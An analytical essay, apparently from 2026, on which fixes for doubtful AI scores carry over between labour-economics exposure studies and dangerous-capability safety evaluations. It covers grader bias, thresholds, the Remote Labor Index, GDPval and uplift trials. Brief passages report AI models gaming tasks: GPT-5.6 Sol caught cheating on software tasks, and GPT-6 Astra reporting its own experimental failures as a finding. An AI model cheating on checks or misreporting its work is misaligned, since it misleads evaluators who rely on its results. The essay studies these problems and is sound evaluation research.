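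Earlier warnings had focused on new flaws. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warned that attackers could exploit newly found flaws faster and on a greater scale than ever, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. The attacks that the NCSC described in November didn't rely on new flaws. The earlier warnings may have been early rather than wrong, or rapid patching may have helped to prevent what they predicted. As with safeguards, the incident counts can't show which explanation is right.

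A clearer test may come soon. On 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, which contained no planted flaw. That result came too late to forecast the autumn's attacks. But if such tests are valid, successful attacks on well-defended systems should become more common once criminals can get models this capable. The NCSC's annual report also forecasts that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

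### What data would allow a proper test?

Current incident reports rarely contain enough detail to test a score. Kobie reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI. To test a capability score, researchers would also need to know:

- which model and version the attackers used, with what framework, and how they got access to it
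- which step of the attack the model helped with, and where people had to step in
- how long the step took, and whether the attackers could have done it without AI
- how many similar attempts failed.

This information is currently split between organisations. Developers can see what people ask their models to do but usually can't tell whether an attack worked. The victim knows that, but often can't identify the model used. If the attacker runs an open model on their own computer, the developer may have no record of it.

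Anthropic's misuse data is a start towards checking these scores against real events. The company sorts cases by attack technique and gives each actor a risk score. It found that the techniques actors asked about distinguished the most dangerous ones, but whether they used a chatbot or a coding tool did not. It expects this to change as more attackers build software that chains the stages of an attack together, like the group in the 2025 espionage campaign. A register of incidents should therefore describe the software attackers build as well as the model they use.

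With a few hundred such reports, researchers could get round some of the obstacles by comparing steps *within* each model. Suppose model A scored higher than model B on exploitation before release, and B scored higher than A on avoiding detection. Later reports show that A helped with exploitation in 80 attacks and with avoiding detection in 20, while the figures for B are 40 and 60. The ratio

(80/20) / (40/60) = 6

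is well above one, as it should be if the scores are valid. Had attackers used A ten times as often, both of its counts would be ten times as large and the ratio would still be 6. The same is true if A's safeguards block 90% of all misuse, or if investigators miss most of the attacks in which AI helped someone hide, as long as they miss the same proportion for both models.

The comparison would fail if the safeguards blocked one kind of request much more than the other, or if attackers chose a model for a step because they had read its published scores. It also couldn't show how many attacks to expect, but it would at least test whether a cyber score identifies the steps a model helps with in real attacks. Nobody can run this comparison for biological weapons because there are too few cases.

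## Which fixes carry over from one field to the other?

Most remedies for doubtful scores can be used for both jobs and weapons. For example, a panel of raters can grade chemistry answers as easily as it can label O\*NET tasks. But each remedy depends on an assumption, and an assumption that is reasonable in a study of 900 occupations may fail when a developer is deciding whether to release a single model.

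### Several raters instead of one

A panel reduces the errors specific to one rater, and pooling ratings as Henseke and colleagues do carries the raters' disagreement into the final estimate. Both steps rely on the raters' errors being at least partly independent, an assumption that holds about as well for graders as for exposure raters. For example, Jin and colleagues noticed GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for answers from OpenAI's models only because they compared its marks with those of five other graders.

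Panels of experts who estimate risks also need to decide how to combine their estimates, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. Suppose three experts put the annual chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The plain average is about 2%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is about 0.8%. A developer that tolerates a risk of at most 1% would be over its limit using the plain average but not using the geometric mean. Publishing all three estimates lets readers see how much the result depends on the method, just as Henseke and colleagues print all nine of their results next to the pooled one.

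Shared bias is as much of a problem as before, and it may be worse in safety evaluation, where a few groups produce much of the evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from one METR programme. By Costa's calculation, the results are more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half. The audit covers general capabilities and isn't a census, but the same caution applies to a safety report in which ten results come from one test, because they share its tasks and graders and any mistakes in either.

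### Ranks instead of levels

Economists can often ignore a rater's tendency to score high or low. Espinal Maya shows formally that standardising the scores removes a constant difference between two raters from a regression. For example, Claude Sonnet's ratings averaged 8.6 points higher than Claude Haiku's on a 100-point scale, and standardising removes that gap.

Agreement on how models rank doesn't help a developer with a fixed threshold, because graders can rank the models identically and still disagree about which ones reach it. In this invented example, five graders score three models on a dangerous task, and the developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 or higher.

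| Grader | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 | 51 | A, B and C |
| 2 | 58 | 52 | 44 | A and B |
| 3 | 54 | 47 | 41 | A |
| 4 | 71 | 49 | 30 | A |
| 5 | 48 | 40 | 33 | None |

All five graders rank A above B and B above C, so the rank correlation between any two graders is 1. But the number of models that score above the threshold for stronger safeguards ranges from none to three, depending on the grader. The average scores are 58.6, 48.6 and 39.8, which puts only A above the threshold. If all five graders mark ten points too low, B should be above it too, and if they mark ten points too high, none of the models should be.

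Something very similar happened with the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). AI agents attempt real freelance projects from start to finish, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Human judging is expensive, so the organisers built an automated judge and set its pass mark to match the human verdicts on four older models. Those models had passed on 3.3% of projects between them.

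The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later test of the automated judge on two newer models. The judge still ranked the models well (a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human verdicts). But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Both models would have exceeded a 10% threshold according to the automated judge, but not according to the human judges.

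The center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still poor at using the software for that. The AI worker and the AI judge therefore share a weakness, which matters more as the workers get better at producing things that look right.

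When a safety test corrects an automated grader against specialists' marks, the correction may hold only for models like those whose output the specialists marked. Developers usually most need to assess a new model, so specialists would have to mark a fresh sample for each major release.

In safety work, ranks can still help a developer choose which model or risk to examine first. A developer also needs only a ranking to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one that everybody can already use. But that argument is only as strong as the evidence that the old model is safe, and a few years without a disaster are weak evidence.

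### What does a wrong score cost?

The same random error does very different damage in a regression and at a threshold. In a regression with one predictor, random error in that predictor multiplies the estimated effect, on average, by

λ = variance of the true scores / (variance of the true scores + variance of the error)

Suppose that true exposure has a standard deviation of 10 points across occupations and that the error has a standard deviation of 5. Then λ is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. If ten points of exposure really reduce job growth by 2 percentage points, the economist will typically find a reduction of 1.6. The direction is right, and an economist who knows λ can divide by it to recover the 2. (Espinal Maya's estimate of λ for one set of ratings is 0.88.)

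The estimate doesn't always shrink. The formula assumes the error is unrelated to the true score and to the outcome. If the regression includes a control correlated with exposure, such as remote work, noise in the exposure score can shift some of AI's effect onto the control.

Suppose a developer uses a test with the same error to decide which models need safeguards. A model is dangerous if its true score is above 50. Of 100 models near that threshold, 50 have a true score of 55 and 50 have a true score of 45. If the developer adds safeguards to every model that scores above 50, random error will leave about eight of the dangerous models without safeguards and add unneeded safeguards to about eight of the harmless ones.

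Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and here we assume it is ten times as bad. The next table shows what happens if the developer adds the safeguards at a lower score.

| Safeguards required above | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost (in false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 87 |
| 45 | 1.1 | 25.0 | 36 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 42.1 | 43 |

The developer gets the best result by acting well below the score that marks real danger, even though half of the harmless models then get safeguards they don't need. Google DeepMind similarly sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels. The right margin depends on the size of the test's error and on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to safeguard a harmless one, so a developer that hasn't measured its test's reliability can't choose the margin sensibly.

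The table is also based on the assumption that errors raise and lower scores equally often, but weak elicitation only lowers them. If it lowered every model's score by five points, an action threshold of 45 would miss as many dangerous models as a threshold of 50 does in the table.

Economists face this problem too when someone uses their scores as a cut-off, for example to decide which occupations qualify for retraining money. A mistake in the cut-off is unfair to the workers just below it, but the government can correct it the following year.

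### Testing against a simpler rival

Coelli and Borland's comparison of automation scores with older job categories is probably the most useful method for evaluators to copy. It detects scores that only repeat what people already knew. The full comparison needs an outcome to predict and a fair number of cases, and dangerous-capability tests have neither. But evaluators can run a weaker version on scores they already have, by checking how well other information about a model predicts its test result.

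In Zhu's study of professional-work benchmarks, a model's release date and size predicted 46% of the variation in scores, while a simple average of the model's other results predicted 77%. If a virology or hacking test gave similar figures, the test's developer should report them next to the score.

Zhu also argues that a ranking of models released months apart is largely a ranking by release date, so comparisons are more informative among models from the same period. To judge whether a new model is unusually good at virology, an evaluator should compare it with models released around the same time, not with last year's.

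The rival test measures how well scores distinguish between models, so it can't show whether any of them is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that top its general capability index. The index could have ranked all six correctly without showing this. Similarly, a biology test that adds nothing to a ranking might still help to set a threshold, if its tasks resemble the dangerous ones closely enough.

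### Weighting by observed use

Exposure scores that count only the tasks people actually use AI for are valid only if that use is frequent and visible, and if the people whose use is visible resemble everyone else. Yin and Ogut's reweighting showed that the last condition is doubtful even for ordinary office work.

Weighting test results by observed use doesn't work for misuse. Suppose a developer has confirmed 1,000 cases of misuse, of which 700 involve fraud, 300 involve malware and none involves biology. If the developer weights its test results by these shares, biology gets a weight of zero, and the model's overall risk score won't change however good the model becomes at designing pathogens. That weight would be justified only if nobody wanted to misuse the model for biology, but the absence of confirmed cases could also mean that safeguards stopped the people who tried or that nobody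 noticed the misuse.

Researchers measuring exposure can reasonably treat an unused ability as unimportant for now, because adoption that starts slowly in one office does little harm and the next data release will show any change. Safety evaluators, however, are often trying to prevent even the first harmful use of an ability.

Usage data is more helpful for cyberattacks, where there are many cases. Google DeepMind used these cases to choose typical attacks to study, which seems the right use of such data. It can show evaluators which tasks to add to a test, but they shouldn't use it to remove tasks or mark down a high score.

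### Combining steps

An attack fails if any step fails, so evaluators can multiply the steps' success rates, as in the O-ring model, or use a weakest-link rule, which takes the success rate of the hardest step. Multiplying assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at another, while the weakest-link rule assumes that everyone who passes the hardest step also passes the others.

Active Site's trial shows how much the two rules' predictions can differ. The figures below compare the share of participants predicted to complete all three core tasks under each rule with the share who did.

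| | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the three rates | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.61 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Weakest link (the lowest of the three rates) | 15.6% | 11.8% | 1.32 |

The true completion rate can't be higher than the weakest-link figure, since nobody can finish the sequence without passing its hardest step. So an evaluator with only the separate success rates could have estimated that between 2% and 16% of the AI group would finish, assuming that people who are good at one task are no worse than average at the others. That range is too wide for most decisions. Both rules also implied that AI would help, although the actual ratio is very uncertain because only nine people finished.

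Evaluators can narrow the range only by following the same people, or the same AI agents, through several steps. Economists could learn from the laboratory trial here, because they have two good theories of how tasks combine but little data on the same workers at each stage of a job.

Averages can also mislead about a single task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI models on Epoch AI's tasks by the standards the group applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. That mistake would make the conclusion wrong even if most of the experiment was fine.

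### Having the model do the work

The most valuable practice economists have taken from AI evaluation is running the model on the task instead of asking someone to guess how well it would do. This shows what AI can do in a job only if the test tasks represent that job and the testers get good work out of the model.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's on 47.6% of those tasks.

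Grading one comparison took over an hour, and the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them almost as often (66%), but agreement on individual comparisons doesn't show whether a grader's errors favour AI. The RLI judge is an example of how serious that bias can be.

Later models have done much better, though the way testers report the results makes it hard to say by how much. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1932 on its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, in June. These scores are Elo ratings, like those of chess players, which describe how often one model's work beats another's. In the standard formula, a model that is d points ahead wins a share of comparisons equal to

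1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another is predicted to win 64% of the time. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating of 1932 doesn't measure how much of the work an employer would accept. Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on a second version, but that doesn't mean it is worse than Fable 5. An economist who wants to know what share of a job AI can do needs an absolute measure, and these ratings only show how models compare with each other.

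### Worker-graded tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) cover far more occupations. They turned O\*NET tasks into specific assignments, gave them to more than 40 models, and asked people with experience in the job to rate the results from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 means a manager would find the work minimally sufficient without edits. The paper uses more than 17,000 ratings. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate of leading models rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

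The length of task a model can do depends heavily on the pass mark. In early 2024, leading models had a 50% chance of doing minimally sufficient work on a three-hour task. If the work has to be of average quality (a rating of 8), the length of task they could do with the same chance drops to nine minutes. Yet by the paper's fitted slope, the higher pass mark lowers the success rate on a three-hour task only from 50% to about 40%. Success depends so little on task length that a small change in the success rate corresponds to a huge change in length. Safety evaluators who express a threshold as a length of task could run into the same problem.

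The results also can't replace exposure scores for whole occupations. Models succeeded on 71% of tasks in construction and 56% in computer and mathematical work, the reverse of their order in exposure scores. This is because the test included only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, which leaves only the paperwork in a builder's job. To score the whole job, an economist would have to combine the success rate with the share of the job that passed this screening, which again relies on a language model's estimate of what language models can do.

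GDPval has a milder form of this problem, since GPT-4o classified tasks as digital or non-digital, which determined which occupations qualified. In a more extreme case, *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) used one language model to write practical exams for work tasks, the answer keys and the programs that graded the answers. Only 149 of 2,058 tasks (7%) were suitable for a text-only exam. The leading models' median scores were between 65% and 79%. The researchers checked that each answer key got full marks from its grading program. This catches faulty programs, but if the model misunderstands a tax rule, the key will be wrong and the program will still give it full marks. Such exams are easy to update, but people need to check a sample of them before anybody relies on the scores.

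### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring finished work, and its scores have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard when the test came out in October 2025, and Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026).

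The score has doubled roughly every three months, which can't continue for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%. Hinchcliffe also warns that 41.3% isn't the share of jobs AI could take, because the projects are a limited selection of remote freelance work and leave out most of what an employee does with other people.

Not all of the increase comes from better models. By mid-2026 the testers were using stronger agent software, allowing up to 24 hours per project and adding a separate AI critic that sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while other models had $50, because its tokens cost more and it would otherwise often have run out of money. These choices are sensible for finding out what each model can do. But economists who adopt this method also take on the elicitation problem, because a rise in the score may partly reflect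 more effort by the testers.

The center also tried another practice from AI evaluation, summarising each model by the length of human task it could complete, as AISI does for hacking. This worked less well because success on these projects didn't fall as the human working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly. Task length may be a reasonable measure of difficulty for software and hacking but a poor one elsewhere, including perhaps in a biology laboratory.

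### Refusals and cheating

Performance test results depend on how testers count refusals. Fable 5 refuses some requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8's answers counted, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures.

Economists and safety evaluators should treat refusals differently. A worker who uses the public version of a model gets the refusal or the older model's answer, so that response belongs in a measure of what AI does for that worker. For a safety evaluator, the refusal hides the ability the test is meant to measure. The two fields therefore need different scores, even for the same model and tasks.

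Cheating also affects both fields. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. If an automated check accepts the result, the model looks more capable than it is. Raters who read task descriptions can't be fooled this way, so economists who switch to performance tests take on a new problem.

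Even so, switching from rating task descriptions to testing models on projects is worthwhile. A rating can stay wrong for years, while a failed project shows what the model got wrong, and the next model can try it again. Epoch AI has already dropped a chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Dropping it makes later models' average scores look slightly worse than they should. But none of these tests measures employment, so economists still need the comparison with real jobs.

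### Trials twice a year

METR researcher Luca Righetti, who helped to run Active Site's trial, proposes checking safety evaluators' scores with randomised trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers would still run cheap benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would show how much the benchmark results mean. A trial for every release isn't practical, because developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

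Righetti argues that money isn't the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The gap in cost therefore isn't always as large as SecureBio suggested. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million. Righetti adds that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which raises a benchmark's cost per useful year. That is fair, but a trial's result also goes out of date when better models appear.

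Finding the staff is harder. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, so running two trials a year at that pace would require at least two such teams. Righetti expects later trials to take less time.

The proposal's main weakness is how little a trial of this size can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between two success rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

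n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. Take the 6.6% of the internet group who completed all three tasks as p₁. Righetti gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and detecting it would take about 80 people per group, almost exactly the size of the Active Site trial. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 320 per group. Regular trials of the present size could therefore warn of a dramatic change but would often miss a moderate one.

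Laboratory trials couldn't produce a formula for converting benchmark scores into uplift, at least not soon. Costa studied the simpler problem of converting scores from one version of a benchmark to another. Comparisons based on six or seven models could reliably detect an error in the slope of the conversion only if it was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% error would take 23 to 31 models scored on both versions. Laboratory trials are much noisier than benchmarks, so they would probably need more models.

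Even if 23 to 31 models were enough, testing them would take four to five years at two trials a year, with three models tested separately in each trial. Righetti says letting participants use an additional model adds little to the cost. But if everyone can use every model, as in the Active Site trial, researchers can't tell which model helped, and testing each one with a separate group requires more participants.

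Trial results could also arrive late. A developer that releases a model just after one trial has started might wait six months for the next, two more for the laboratory work and, at Active Site's pace, another six for the results. Righetti therefore limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that hosts the model itself can tighten its filters the same day, which isn't possible once anyone can download the weights. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide in advance which results would trigger them.

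With those limits, the proposal seems sound. Developers most need to know about large effects, and at present nobody would reliably notice one. Publishing forecasts before each trial, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for this one, would also show over time whether experts usually err in the same direction. The trials would be more useful if they reported each participant's success at each step, because evaluators could then combine the steps without guessing how they are related.

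### Verdicts

| Fix | What it corrects | What it assumes | Verdict in the other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of raters, with disagreement reported (economics to safety) | Errors peculiar to one rater | Raters' errors are partly independent | Carries over, but leaves shared bias in place |
| Ranks instead of levels (economics to safety) | Generous or strict raters | Only the order matters | Fails at thresholds; helps to decide what to test first |
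| Test against a simpler rival (economics to safety) | Old information under a new name | An outcome, or at least scores on other tests | Carries over well, but can't show where a threshold should be |
| Weighting by observed use (economics to safety) | The gap between potential and practice | Use is frequent and visible | Carries over poorly; helps to choose tasks for cyber tests |
| Multiplying steps or taking the weakest link (both directions) | Averaging over steps that all have to succeed | A known relationship between steps | Carries over only with data on the same people or agents at several steps |
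| Running the model on the task (safety to economics) | Guesses about what AI can do | Representative tasks and good elicitation | Carries over well, but brings elicitation problems and cheating with it |
| Regular trials to check cheap tests (gives safety an outcome, as economics has) | Scores with no known link to real uplift | Large effects and reversible releases | Worth doing for hosted models; too few trials to convert scores into risk |
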